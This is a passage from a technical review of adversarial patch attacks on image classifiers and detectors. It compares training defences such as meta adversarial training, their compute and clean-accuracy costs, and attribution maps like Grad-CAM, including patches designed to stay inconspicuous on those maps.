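For their test attacks, they searched for new patches rather than reusing those stored during training. The searches started from random pixels or from pieces of real images, or allowed only smooth patterns. For each kind of search, they tried 21 combinations of step size and momentum, a setting that lets earlier gradients influence the current step. They also carried the best patch found so far through training, improving it after every epoch. The table gives accuracy under the attack that lowered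 it most. An ordinary network classified 55% of the unaltered images correctly.

| Patches in training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Random pixels | 2% |
| Image-specific | 6% |
| One patch per batch of 128 images | 6% |
| One patch, updated alongside the weights | 9% |
| Pool of 1,000 patches (meta adversarial training) | 53% |

The gap between the last row and the others is far larger than any plausible variation between runs. Part of it may still come from how Metzen and colleagues set up the other methods. They note that these methods are very sensitive to the step size of the training attack, which they tuned only to some extent, and that a better value might help. Their own method needs no such tuning because its pool contains many step sizes. Metzen also co-wrote the earlier paper on shared training, one of the methods that did poorly here.

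### Overfitting to a few patches

When a network learns to ignore the features of a single training patch, the patch then changes only slightly, so training may stay within one small region of possible patches. Metzen and colleagues point out that a classifier with 200 classes probably has at least 200 separate local optima, one for each class a patch could imitate. Small gradient steps rarely move a patch from one optimum to another, so the network may never be trained on most of them.

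To find out which parts of their method prevent this, they removed one part at a time and kept the pool of 1,000:

| Change to the method | New searches | Patch carried through training | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 55% | 53% |
| One gradient step instead of five | 53% | 46% | 45% |
| No averaging ($\sigma = 1$) | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| No target classes | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| One random patch instead of the worst of five | 50% | 52% | 48% |

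The first column gives the lowest average accuracy for any kind of new search. The last column uses the worst attack in each run, so it can be lower than the other two. Choosing the worst of ten instead of the worst of five brought no further gain.

When training used only one gradient step, new searches did no more damage than they did against the full method, but a patch carried over from earlier epochs reduced accuracy to 46%. Training had made harmful patches harder to find but had not made them harmless. Leaving out averaging or targets had a similar but smaller effect. An evaluation that only started new searches against the finished network would have rated these variants at least as robust as the full method.

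All four variants still reached at least 45%, compared with 9% for a single patch, so extra steps and averaging explain little of the difference. The remaining factors are the size of the pool and the patterns its patches start from. Accuracy fell to 23% when the pool started from random pixels instead of pieces of real images, so starting patterns account for a large share of the difference. Larger pools also consistently improved robustness in the learning curves on Tiny ImageNet.

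A separate experiment better isolates the effect of the number of patches. Metzen and colleagues trained a detector to locate traffic lights in street scenes, with patches that covered 0.45% of the picture and stayed off the lights. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses lights or reports lights that aren't there. All versions scored 0.41 on clean images. Under attack from smooth patches, the detector trained with a pool of ten patches and three gradient steps scored 0.35. With one gradient step, the detector scored 0.27 when trained with a pool of ten and 0.17 when trained with a single patch, about the same as the undefended detector's 0.16.

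The last drop may come partly from a poor step size, as well as from having fewer patches. Each stored patch gets a random step size, so the version with one patch depended on a single draw. Shafahi and colleagues' method also uses one patch, with a step size of 0.01, and scored 0.26 in the same test.

Incremental Patch Generation, the method in *IPG*, is meant to produce varied patches faster, again for object detection. It optimises a patch on a random sample of about 550 images, saves a copy, and continues optimising the patch on a new sample. This produced 25 patches in 113 hours, while the conventional method took 49 hours to make one from the full set of 23,453 images. The developers then trained YOLOv5, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs from the COCO collection with 50 such patches. They made the patches before training and did not update them as the detector's weights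 changed.

Before training, the patches made the detector miss 62.1% of the objects. Afterwards, it missed 16.2% with the patches it had trained on, but 58.8% with new patches made against the trained detector. The miss rate therefore fell by 46 points against familiar patches and only 3 points against new ones, a comparatively small gain for what the developers see as an improvement in the detector's inherent robustness. The 16.2% may also be too low, because the detector's average precision with familiar patches was 0.755, well above its 0.468 on clean test images. A patch shouldn't make objects easier to find, so this test probably reused images from training. If so, the detector may have memorised the images as well as the patches.

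### Whether image-specific training carries over

Results seem to conflict on whether image-specific training also protects against universal patches. Rao and colleagues made universal patches from 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. When the target was the first of the ten classes, the error was 74.8% for the ordinary network and 9.1% for the network trained with full location optimisation. The trained network already misclassified 8.8% of unaltered test images, so the patch had almost no effect on it. On Tiny ImageNet, by contrast, image-specific training raised accuracy under universal patches only from 2% to 6%.

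| | Rao and colleagues | Metzen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 32 by 32 pixels, 10 classes | 64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes |
| Search for each training patch | 25 steps, patch can move | 5 steps, random position |
| Patch size | 8 by 8 pixels, 6.25% of the image | 24 by 24 pixels, 14% of the image |
| Universal patch in the test | Same position on every image | Varying positions, centre included |
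| Reported result | One target class, as an example | Worst of many attacks |

The Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy against the worst image-specific patches can't have been above about 6% either, because the inequality between the two losses has a counterpart for accuracy. The training therefore failed to protect the network even against the kind of patch it used, so the result doesn't show that protection against image-specific patches failed to carry over to patches that work across many images.

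The search for patches during training was probably too weak. Metzen and colleagues started each image-specific patch from random pixels and drew its step size from the same range they used for their pool. Two thirds of those draws are below 0.01, so in five steps most patches could change each pixel by no more than 5% of its range. They stayed close to random noise, and training on random noise gave no protection. Small steps work in a pool because changes to its patches accumulate from one image to the next. But small steps can't be the whole explanation, because shared training used a step size of 0.2, enough to reach any pixel value in five steps, and also ended at 6%.

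Shafahi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although it concerns faint perturbations and not patches. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 against image-specific perturbations, one with a weak search (a single gradient step per image) and one with a strong search (projected gradient ascent). When attacked with universal perturbations, the first network classified 51.0% of the images correctly and the second 86.1%. Wu and colleagues' face-recognition networks also fit this pattern, since they trained with longer searches and held up well against a fairly weak universal attack.

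The 9.1% error on CIFAR-10 may also be too optimistic. On Tiny ImageNet, only a few combinations of step size and momentum turned random pixels into effective patches against the networks with image-specific or shared training, so an attacker who tried one standard setting could easily have judged them robust. The error rate of Rao and colleagues' random-position network also depended on the strength of the attack, rising from 18.1% to 57.2% when the image-specific attack went from 100 to 1,000 steps. Keeping the patch off the centre also made the defence easier, although using the same position on every image should have helped the attacker.

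A stronger search during training might still not have been enough on Tiny ImageNet. The patches there covered more than twice the share of the image and could hide the object, so for some images the network may have had no way to resist a patch made specifically for that image. Shafahi and colleagues described a similar limit for faint perturbations. They considered image-specific training on ImageNet impossible at the strengths that universal attacks commonly use. Image-specific training therefore seems a reasonable defence against universal patches when the patches are small and the search is thorough. When patches are large and can land on the object, training on universal patches is easier for the network and closer to what a sticker can do.

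## What the training costs in compute and clean accuracy

Stronger searches and larger pools of patches generally made networks more robust, but every extra search step takes computing time. Training on images with a corner or a face covered could also make a network worse at classifying ordinary photographs, which will be most of its input in use.

### Counting passes through the network

Nearly all the computing time goes into forward passes, which turn an image into class scores, and backward passes, which work out how the loss changes with the weights or the pixels. An ordinary training step needs one of each per image. A patch optimised for $K$ gradient steps adds $K$ of each. Choosing the worst of $F$ candidate patches adds $F$ forward passes, because comparing losses requires no gradients. Metzen and colleagues therefore put the cost of one training step at

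$$(K+1)(n_f+n_b) + F\,n_f ,$$

where $n_f$ and $n_b$ are the costs of a forward and a backward pass. With $F=1$ the last term disappears, since the algorithm draws one patch at random and has nothing to compare.

Searching over patch positions also adds forward passes. The search used by Rao and colleagues doubles the attack's forward passes if it tries one random direction per iteration, and multiplies them by five if it tries all four. The number of backward passes stays the same. The table applies these counts to the settings from the last two sections and shows the passes for each patched image, including the weight update.

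| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| Image-specific patch, 5 steps | 6 | 6 |
| Pool of patches, worst of 5, then 5 steps | 11 | 6 |
| Random position, 25 steps | 26 | 26 |
| One random direction per iteration, 25 steps | 51 | 26 |
| Full location optimisation, 25 steps | 126 | 26 |
| Gradient shortcut with 30 candidates, 50 steps | 82 | 52 |
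| Full grey search on faces, 50 steps | over 1,000 | 51 |

### Measured training times

On Tiny ImageNet, ordinary training took Metzen and colleagues about 11 hours on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Meta adversarial training took about two days, only an hour more than image-specific training with the same number of steps.

Adversarial training took two days instead of 11 hours, about 4.4 times as long, although five attack steps would make it six times as long if every pass took the same time. The likely reason is that backward passes take less computation in the attack than in training. A weight update requires gradients for both the weights and the intermediate features, and each of these takes about as much computation as a forward pass. The attack requires only the feature gradients, which carry the error back to the pixels. If a forward pass counts as one unit, an attack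 step takes two units and a weight update three. Five attack steps and an update then take 13 units instead of 3, or about 4.3 times as long.

The same count doesn't match the single extra hour, because comparing five candidates should add five units, or about 18 hours. The one-hour figure may be for the version that draws one stored patch at random, which reached 48% accuracy under the strongest attack instead of 53%.

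By this estimate, Rao and colleagues' training took about 9 times as long as ordinary training when the patches were placed at random, 14 times as long with location optimisation in one random direction, and 26 times as long with full location optimisation. Putting patches on every image instead of half of each batch would roughly double these multiples. Such increases are practical for a 20-layer network and 32-pixel images, but much less so for a large network that already takes weeks to train.

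Fine-tuning an already trained network avoids most of this computation. Wu and colleagues could run over 1,000 forward passes per image because they trained for only five epochs on about 3,200 photographs of faces. Gittings and colleagues needed 2 to 3 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, to fine-tune an ImageNet classifier with Vax-a-Net. Their generator produces a patch in under a second, while the usual method of optimising a universal patch takes several minutes. Each of their 500 initial "epochs" must have covered only a small sample of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, because 500 full passes would take far longer than three hours.

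All these methods leave the network's architecture unchanged, so they don't slow down classification, unlike defences that filter each incoming image. Gittings and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per image for VGG-19 with or without their training. A filter that smooths out areas of sharp detail increased this to 0.32 seconds, and one that finds suspicious regions and paints over them increased it to 1.35 seconds. The filters also reduced VGG-19's accuracy on clean images from 69.2% to 47.6% and 49.2%.

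Limited compute also restricts how strong the training attack can be. Cosgrove and colleagues tested their networks with an attack that trains a small network for every image to choose the patch's texture and position, but they considered that it needed too much compute to use in training. Rao and colleagues' test attack ran for 6,000 iterations per image, which takes 30,000 forward passes with full location optimisation, compared with 125 passes for a training patch. A real attacker can easily do that much computation for one photograph.

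### Better pixels or better positions

Full location optimisation gave the lowest error on CIFAR-10 in Rao and colleagues' main experiment, but it took the most computation. They therefore trained another set of networks with 50 forward passes per patch, which allowed random placement to take 50 pixel steps but full location optimisation only 10. The table gives the robust test error under the strong attack with full location optimisation.

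| Patches in training | Forward passes | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed position, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 76.9% | 91.6% |
| Random position, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 35.7% | 20.0% |
| One random direction, 25 steps | 50 | 25 | 62.8% | 10.4% |
| Full location optimisation, 10 steps | 50 | 10 | 56.5% | 23.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adding pixel steps reduced the error far more than searching over positions did. With random placement, doubling the steps from 25 to 50 reduced the error from 63.3% to 35.7%. On the traffic signs, trying one random direction per iteration gave about half the error of random placement.

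The comparison isn't quite fair, because random placement used five times as many backward passes as full location optimisation. In the units above, each patch took 100 with random placement, 75 with one random direction and 60 with full location optimisation. On CIFAR-10, a fairer comparison is with the original 25-step version of full location optimisation, which took 150 units. Its error was 45.1%, so random placement still did better with less computation. The random-direction method's advantage on the traffic signs also holds, since it used less computation than random placement.

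Results from the ordinary networks may explain why the two datasets differ. On CIFAR-10, a strong attack with the patch fixed near the top left corner made the ordinary network fail on 99.9% of the images. If almost any position works, searching over positions adds little, and the quality of the pixels matters more. On the traffic signs, the same fixed position produced an error of only 12.5%, compared with 98.8% when the patch could move. A training patch at a random position may therefore often be harmless there, however long the algorithm optimizes its pixels.

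As a rough guide, a developer could use the computation to optimise the patch's pixels if an ordinary network fails wherever the patch is, and use some of it to search for weak positions if the network fails only at certain ones. The evidence for this comes from only two small datasets and one network per setting. On the traffic signs, extra pixel steps with random placement raised the error from 16.4% to 20.0%, which may be variation between training runs. Rao and colleagues also expect location optimisation to become more worthwhile with a more efficient search than theirs.

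### Accuracy on unaltered images

Clean accuracy changed little in most experiments, and in several it rose.

| Study | Images | Patches in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Random position | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| | | Full location optimisation | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| | GTSRB | Random position | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| | | Full location optimisation | 97.3% | 97.3% |
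| Metzen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | Image-specific | 55% | 57% |
| | | One patch per batch | 55% | 58% |
| | | One patch, updated alongside the weights | 55% | 49% |
| | | Pool of 1,000 patches | 55% | 59% |
| Wu and colleagues | Faces of ten people | Image-specific, four versions | 98.9% | 97.5% to 98.7% |
| | US traffic signs | Image-specific, 16 versions | 98.7% | 92.5% to 97.5% |
| Cosgrove and colleagues | PASCAL3D+ (objects) | Rao and colleagues' method | 98.8% | 96.0% |
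| | GTSRB | Rao and colleagues' method | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Gittings and colleagues | ImageNet | Generated by a second network | 78.8% | 80.3% |

Apart from the six-point loss on Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy losses are larger than they look because the networks made few mistakes to begin with. On PASCAL3D+, the error rate rose from 1.2% to 4.0%, more than tripling the number of mistakes. The losses on traffic signs are also larger than they look, since accuracy there is typically about 95%.

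The ImageNet row is for Inception-ResNet-v2, a large convolutional network, and Gittings and colleagues report that VGG-19 and Inception-v3 also kept their accuracy. This is the only row with full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, but the training also included extra images of the ten classes that the patches imitated. Accuracy on those classes rose from 77.2% to 88.4% for Inception-ResNet-v2 and from 61.6% to 90.8% for VGG-19. The ten classes make up only 1% of the test images, so they directly account for about 0.1 points of Inception-ResNet-v2's 1.5-point gain. The rest may come from the patches or from further training. Fine-tuning the same network for as long without patches would distinguish these two explanations.

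### The contrast with faint perturbations

Adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image usually lowers clean accuracy. Metzen and colleagues repeated their Tiny ImageNet experiment with universal perturbations instead of patches, changing each colour value by up to 20 levels out of 255. Clean accuracy fell from 55% to 48% with image-specific training and with a pool of 1,000 perturbations, and to 46% with a single perturbation. The architecture and most training settings were the same as with patches, so the different effect on clean accuracy probably comes from the kind of attack.

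Training against faint perturbations reduces clean accuracy more than patch training in some cases but not others. Wu and colleagues also trained networks against faint perturbations, starting with weak ones and doubling their strength in stages. On faces, this reduced accuracy from 98.9% to 96.2% at a strength of 8 levels and to 80.9% at 32 levels, more than any version of their patch training. On traffic signs, accuracy was 99.1% at 4 levels and 98.7% at 8 levels, so mild training against faint perturbations did not reduce accuracy, while every version of patch training reduced it by at least one percentage point.

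Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are "far away" enough from clean ones that training on them doesn't affect how the network generalises to clean images. They add that the patches may act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from merely memorising its training images. Metzen and colleagues also describe their method as an effective regulariser.

### Does distance explain it?

Patches move images further from the clean originals than small perturbations spread over every pixel do, but only about twice as far in this example. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each value by up to 20/255 moves a Tiny ImageNet picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 8.7. Replacing a 24 by 24 square with unrelated pixels moves it by about 17, if the old and new pixel values are both spread evenly over the range.

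The way Metzen and colleagues trained their networks raises a stronger objection. In their published algorithm, every weight update uses patched images, so everything the network learns about clean photographs comes from patched ones. If patched images were too far from clean ones to affect performance on them, the network should have done badly on clean images, but it did better than the ordinary network. Training with a single evolving patch also counts against the explanation, because accuracy fell by six points even though those images were just as far from clean ones. Perhaps that network came to depend on seeing a familiar patch in every image.

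A simpler explanation is that most of a patched image is an ordinary photograph with the correct label. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch leaves 86% of the pixels unchanged, and the network can learn from them as usual. A faint perturbation changes the entire image, so the network has to stop relying on any detail that a slight change can reverse, even if that detail helps on clean images.

### Do patches act as a regulariser?

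If the gain comes from regularisation, non-adversarial patches should produce it too. Rao and colleagues' occlusion network, trained with random pixels at random positions, is a suitable control. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 9.1%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network and 8.8% for full location optimisation. With 10,000 test images, the difference between 9.1% and 8.8% could easily be chance. On the traffic signs, the occlusion network had the lowest error, at 2.0%, while full location optimisation and the ordinary network both had 2.7%. So any gain seems to come from covering part of the image, and optimising the pixels seems to add little or nothing.

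Regularisation should also help most where a network has memorised its training images without learning to classify new ones well. The table roughly fits this. The largest gain was on Tiny ImageNet, where the ordinary network got 45% of the test images wrong, and all but one of the losses were in networks that already classified over 98% of test images correctly. The exception, a Tiny ImageNet network trained from scratch with a single evolving patch, lost six points. But the other losses were all in networks fine-tuned from already trained ones, while most of the gains were in networks trained from scratch, so the starting point may explain the pattern instead.

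Wu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiments show that a stronger training attack can reduce clean accuracy. They compared the full grey search with the gradient shortcut for two rectangle shapes and four numbers of pixel steps. In all eight comparisons, the network trained with the full search was less accurate on clean signs, by 0.6 to 3.3 points. Clean accuracy was also lower with 50 steps than with 7, for both shapes and both searches. The network that best withstood stickers on stop signs had the lowest clean accuracy, 92.5%, although the sticker test used only 40 images.

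The stronger search probably lowers clean accuracy here because it often covers the part of the sign that matters. Two speed limit signs may differ in a single digit, and a network trained to output "45" with the digits hidden can only rely on whatever else is visible. Rao and colleagues kept patches off the centre of each image and left half of each batch clean, and their traffic sign networks lost no clean accuracy. The clean half can't be the whole reason, since they note that training on half clean images still reduces accuracy when the attack is a faint perturbation. Protecting the centre isn't always necessary either, since accuracy rose on Tiny ImageNet even though patches could cover the centre.

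Clean accuracy could stay unchanged even if training limits the influence of each region. Such a limit should hurt the recognition of small objects, but most of these datasets show one large object or face near the middle of the picture, so the network can use evidence from many regions. Clipping local logits in *PatchGuard* also reduced accuracy very little on similarly easy images. Measuring clean accuracy separately for photographs in which the object is small would be a better test.

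## What attribution maps and attack locations show

Clean accuracy shows little about which parts of an image a network relies on. Other methods measure each region's influence more directly. Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients, occlusion tests cover a region and record the change in the score, and location maps show where optimised patches succeed. These methods measure different quantities, so their results can disagree.

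### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described a way to map which positions of a feature map support a given class. Let $h_{i,k}$ be the $k$-th number in the feature vector at position $i$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over all $N$ positions, which gives one weight per feature, and then uses these weights to add up the features at each position:

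$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{i,k}}, \qquad G_i^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, h_{i,k}\Big).$$

The maximum replaces negative values, which mark positions that count against the class, with zero. The result is a coarse grid, 7 by 7 for ResNet-50, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph and usually rescales so that its highest value is 1.

In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, every gradient in the first formula equals $w_{c,k}/N$. Grad-CAM then gives the local logit divided by $N$, with negative values set to zero. In the example of the dog and the toaster, the map for "toaster" is 60/49 at the patch's 4 positions and 0 elsewhere. Rescaling changes 60/49 to 1, so the rescaled map shows where the support for a class is but not how much there is. A network with a cap of 15 would produce the same rescaled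 map, and so would one that had learned to reject the pattern and gave it a local logit of 5.

Each map also covers only one class. Selvaraju and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with more than 99.99% confidence. The probabilities of the two animals fell almost to zero, yet Grad-CAM still located both of them. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. But a softmax probability depends on the scores of all classes, while a map depends on the score of one, so the evidence for the animals could also have stayed largely intact while "airliner" outscored it.

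Grad-CAM can also mislead on VGG networks, because it gives each feature one averaged weight for all positions, while the network's later layers can use the same feature differently at each position. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this with a VGG-like network. They permanently set to zero the connections from the lowest 9 of its 14 rows of positions, so nothing in the bottom 54 pixels of a photograph could affect the answer. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM highlighted parts of that bottom strip.

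### Covering a region

An occlusion test covers a region $r$ with a plain square and records how much the class score falls:

$$D_r^c = s_c(x) - s_c(x_{\setminus r}),$$

where $x_{\setminus r}$ is the image with the region covered. Moving the square across the image produces a map. The method works on any classifier and measures the effect of a real change to the input, but every position of the square needs its own forward pass.

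Selvaraju and colleagues judged Grad-CAM by how well its maps matched occlusion maps. On 2,510 everyday photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map averaged 0.254, where 1 means they rank the regions in the same order and values near 0 mean the orders are unrelated. The other methods in the comparison did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220, but 0.254 is still low. Training may therefore appear to spread the evidence more widely on one kind of map but not on the other.

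Occlusion can underestimate a region's importance when the network can use another region instead. If either the head or the tail is enough to recognise a dog, covering one of them barely changes the score, so both look unimportant. Training against patches also exposes the network to partly covered images, so its score may fall less for that reason alone.

The main limitation of occlusion maps for studying patch attacks is that covering a region measures what it contributes now, not what an attacker could make it contribute. In the example, covering one of the dog's positions lowers the dog's score by 8/49, or 0.16. An attacker who controls that position can add 60/49, or 1.22, to the toaster's score. Limited regional influence refers to how much an attacker can change a score, so an occlusion map of a clean image can't test it.

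### Mapping where patches succeed

An evaluator can measure how vulnerable each image region is to attack by optimising a patch at each position and recording how often it changes the classifier's answer. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) includes maps of these rates for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-small, a classifier that uses a transformer instead of convolutions.

A successful attack proves that a patch at that position can change the network's answer, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no patch there can, because a longer search might have found one. The map of attack locations also doesn't show whether a patch succeeds by raising a wrong class's score or by hiding part of the object. Recording the class scores as well as the successes would show how close each failed attack came to changing the answer.

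### Measuring how widely the evidence is spread

The wider-evidence explanation predicts that the support for the correct class becomes more evenly distributed, and a single number can summarise this. Divide the image into $R$ regions and take each region's contribution from a Grad-CAM or occlusion map. Set negative contributions to zero, then divide by the total to get shares $a_r$ that add up to 1. The normalised entropy of the shares is

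$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \ln a_r ,$$

where a region with a share of zero adds nothing. $H$ is 0 when one region has the entire total and 1 when all regions have equal shares. For four regions with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives 0.68. Four equal shares of 0.25 give 1.

The table shows this for the dog and the toaster. Each of the 49 positions is a region, and the map in each case is for the class with the highest score.

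| Network | Entropy, clean image | Entropy, patched image | Patch's contribution to "toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.77 | 0.36 | 4.90 |
| Wider evidence (31 dog positions instead of 20) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 4.90 |
| Limited regional influence (cap of 15) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.22 |
| Pattern rejection (patch's local logits fall to 5) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

On the patched image, training more than doubles the entropy in all three cases. With the cap and with pattern rejection, the entropy rises only because the winning class has changed from "toaster" to "dog", not because the network uses more of the scene. The clean image shows the difference, because a network that only discounts patches still relies on the same 20 positions there and its entropy stays at 0.77. The patched image is still needed to show whether a patch dominates when it is present.

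Even together, the two entropies don't distinguish a general limit from pattern rejection, because the patch's contribution falls in both cases, and how far it falls depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Telling the two apart requires testing with patches whose textures were absent from training.

The maps from before and after training also need to come from the same images, because a large dog gives a higher entropy than a small one. A high entropy isn't always meaningful, since a uniform map has an entropy of 1 even if it has nothing to do with how the network works.

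### The shark and the wallaby

No published study seems to have measured this entropy, or any similar statistic, in convolutional networks trained on patches, so the evidence for now consists of a few example maps. There may also be no measurements of these networks' effective receptive fields (the pixels that noticeably affect each position). Such measurements would show whether training reduces the number of positions that a patch can affect.

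Gittings and colleagues published Grad-CAM maps for one photograph of a great white shark, using a VGG network before and after Vax-a-Net training. They added a patch designed to make the network classify the photograph as a wallaby. Before training, the network made that error, and its map for "wallaby" highlighted the patch. After training, it still classified the photograph as a great white shark, and its map for that class highlighted the shark and not the patch.

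This compares maps of two different classes, and the networks' maps look more alike when the class is the same. With the patch in place, the undefended network's map for "shark" also highlighted the shark. Gittings and colleagues attribute the error to the patch attracting the network's attention, but the network apparently still had evidence for the shark, and it scored "wallaby" higher. On the photograph without a patch, the two networks' maps for "shark" were similar, so this comparison gives no sign that training made the network use more of the scene.

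The maps for "wallaby" differed more, because the patch did not stand out in the trained network's map. A cap alone might not hide the patch. In the toaster example, the patch would still be the highest point of the map under a cap of 15, since every other position is at zero. A patch disappears from a map only when its contribution falls to roughly the level of its surroundings, so the "wallaby" result fits strong pattern rejection somewhat better than a loose general limit.

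However, this comparison uses only one image, and Grad-CAM can be misleading on VGG networks. All the maps are normalised, so their colours don't show how far the patch's contribution fell. Both networks seem to have received the same patched image. If so, the patch was probably optimised against the undefended network, and a patch optimised against the adversarially trained network might have stood out in that network's map.

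*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares maps from an ordinary Inception-v3 and one adversarially trained against changes to the whole image, using a photograph labelled "cinema". Under two standard attacks, the trained network's maps still highlighted the building, much like the map of the unaltered photograph. This suggests that training preserved the image regions the network usually relies on and did not widen them, though again for only one image.

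*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) shows a different pattern in XCiT-S, a transformer. After adversarial training, its attention maps concentrated on the object and highlighted different parts of it. Maps like these could have lower entropy over the whole image but higher entropy over the object alone, so a study of patch-trained networks should measure both.

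### Where the patches ended up

Rao and colleagues mapped attack locations for their own networks. They ran the attack from 1,000 starts, with 10 steps of full location optimisation each, and recorded where the patches ended up. They made one set of maps from all the patches and another from only those that changed the network's answer.

Patches succeeded at nearly every permitted position against both the ordinary network and the occlusion network, so training on random pixels had not noticeably reduced the vulnerable area. Against networks trained on optimised patches, a patch had to move to particular places to succeed, and many final positions did not produce an error. None of the 1,000 starts succeeded against the network trained with full location optimisation, which was the most robust in the main experiment.

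But a 10-step attack is weak. It is shorter than the attack used in training, and this network also failed on many CIFAR-10 images under longer attacks. The maps therefore show where a patch can succeed within 10 steps, and some positions that look safe are probably vulnerable to a longer attack.

The maps probably also come from one or a few images, because 1,000 starts on each of many images would almost certainly have succeeded somewhere. The centre, where Rao and colleagues allowed no patches, is blank on every map.

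A smaller vulnerable area is consistent with all three explanations, since any of them would leave fewer positions where a short attack works. Comparing maps of the positions that remain vulnerable with occlusion maps of the same images could be more informative. If the network limits how much any region can add to a class's score, successful patches should mostly lie where they hide evidence for the correct class, and a grey square in the same place should lower that class's score too. Patches that succeed where a grey square has no effect would suggest that some patterns can still add a lot to a wrong class's score.

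### Patches that Grad-CAM misses

If the patch doesn't stand out on a Grad-CAM map, it may still be what determines the answer. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, made patches that change the answer while remaining inconspicuous on the map. They looked for the patch that minimises

$$L(\theta, \tilde{x}, t) + \lambda \sum_{i} m_i\, \hat{G}_i^{\,t}(\tilde{x}),$$

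where $\tilde{x}$ is the patched image, $t$ is the target class, $m$ is 1 at the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{G}^{\,t}$ is the target's Grad-CAM map, scaled to add up to 1. The first term makes the target class more probable. The second penalises the share of the map that lies on the patch.

The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels and sat in a corner. They covered 8.2% of the image, so a completely even map would have 8.2% of its total on the patch. GAIN is a VGG-19 network trained with object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate.

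| Network | Share of map on patch, ordinary patch | Share of map on patch, hidden patch | Success, ordinary patch | Success, hidden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.3% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 61.9% | 8.2% | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.3% | 5.3% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| GAIN | 37.9% | 3.2% | 94.3% | 94.7% |

Grad-CAM's averaged weights can't fully explain why the maps highlight areas away from the patch. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 both end in global average pooling, so a Grad-CAM map of the final layer matches the logits at each position. Support for the target class must therefore have come mostly from positions away from the patch. Since only the patch's pixels had changed, the patch probably affected those positions through receptive fields that overlap it. The map can correctly show which positions support the target class without showing which pixels are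 responsible.

Some patches barely appeared on the attribution map even though they weren't trained to avoid it. Subramanya and colleagues made an ordinary universal patch for each of 20 target classes and tested the patches on GAIN. For 15 classes, more than 60% of the map was on the patch. But the "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6% of the images with 0.0% of the map on it, and the "potted plant" patch succeeded on 98.7% with 1.1%.

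An attacker can also make the map look evenly spread. In another experiment on VGG-19, Subramanya and colleagues put the patch in the top left corner and trained it to move the highlight to the top right. The top left corner then had 15.0% of the map and the top right had 7.6%, compared with 77.0% and 1.7% for an ordinary patch. The attack still succeeded on 83.5% of the images. High entropy in the map of a patched image may therefore result from the attack.

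Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, found something similar with patches that people can hardly see. Their attack changes a pixel's brightness but not its basic colour. It places the patch where the network is sensitive and the image's texture hides the changes. Over 99% of the attacks on ImageNet photographs succeeded, but on average the highest point of the Grad-CAM map was outside the patch in about 70% of the adversarial images.

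The 70% miss rate is less striking given that the patches covered 14% of the image, so a randomly chosen point would miss them 86% of the time. The rate was 53.7% for ResNet-50, and two of the four networks were transformers. The map's highest point is also a crude measure, since a patch can account for a large share of the map without containing its peak. The result shows that Grad-CAM can miss an effective patch, but because none of the networks had trained on patches, it doesn't show how often this happens after such training.

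It is harder to hide a patch from an occlusion map. When Subramanya and colleagues tested their hidden patches for GAIN with one, 31.6% of the map was on the patch, well below the 80.4% for ordinary patches but still almost four times the patch's share of the image. The small black box they used covers only part of the patch at a time, and the network may still give the wrong answer because of the part left visible.

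Covering the whole patch with a box should be more reliable, because the covered image no longer depends on the patch's pixels. The drop in the target's score then includes any effect the patch had at distant positions, though the box may have a small effect of its own. This requires knowing where the patch is, but someone testing a defence with patches they placed themselves will know this.

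## Wider use of the scene or rejection of patch-like patterns

An attribution map can show that a patch has lost influence after training, but not whether the network would resist a different kind of patch. Attacking the trained network with patches unlike those used in training is more informative, because the three explanations predict different results.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a developer trains a network on single square patches with similar textures, then changes one thing at a time in the test.

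| Test | Wider evidence | Limited regional influence | Pattern rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar texture | Same protection if the patch is equally strong | Same protection | Little or no protection |
| Unfamiliar shape, same area | Little change unless it hides more of the object | Less protection if the shape reaches more positions | Less protection only if the network relies on the outline |
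| Several patches, same total area | Less protection if they hide several important parts | Less protection, because more positions can contribute | Little change if the network still rejects the smaller pieces |
| Harmless occlusion | Better than an ordinary network | No direct gain | No direct gain |

Texture separates the explanations most clearly, because only pattern rejection depends on it.

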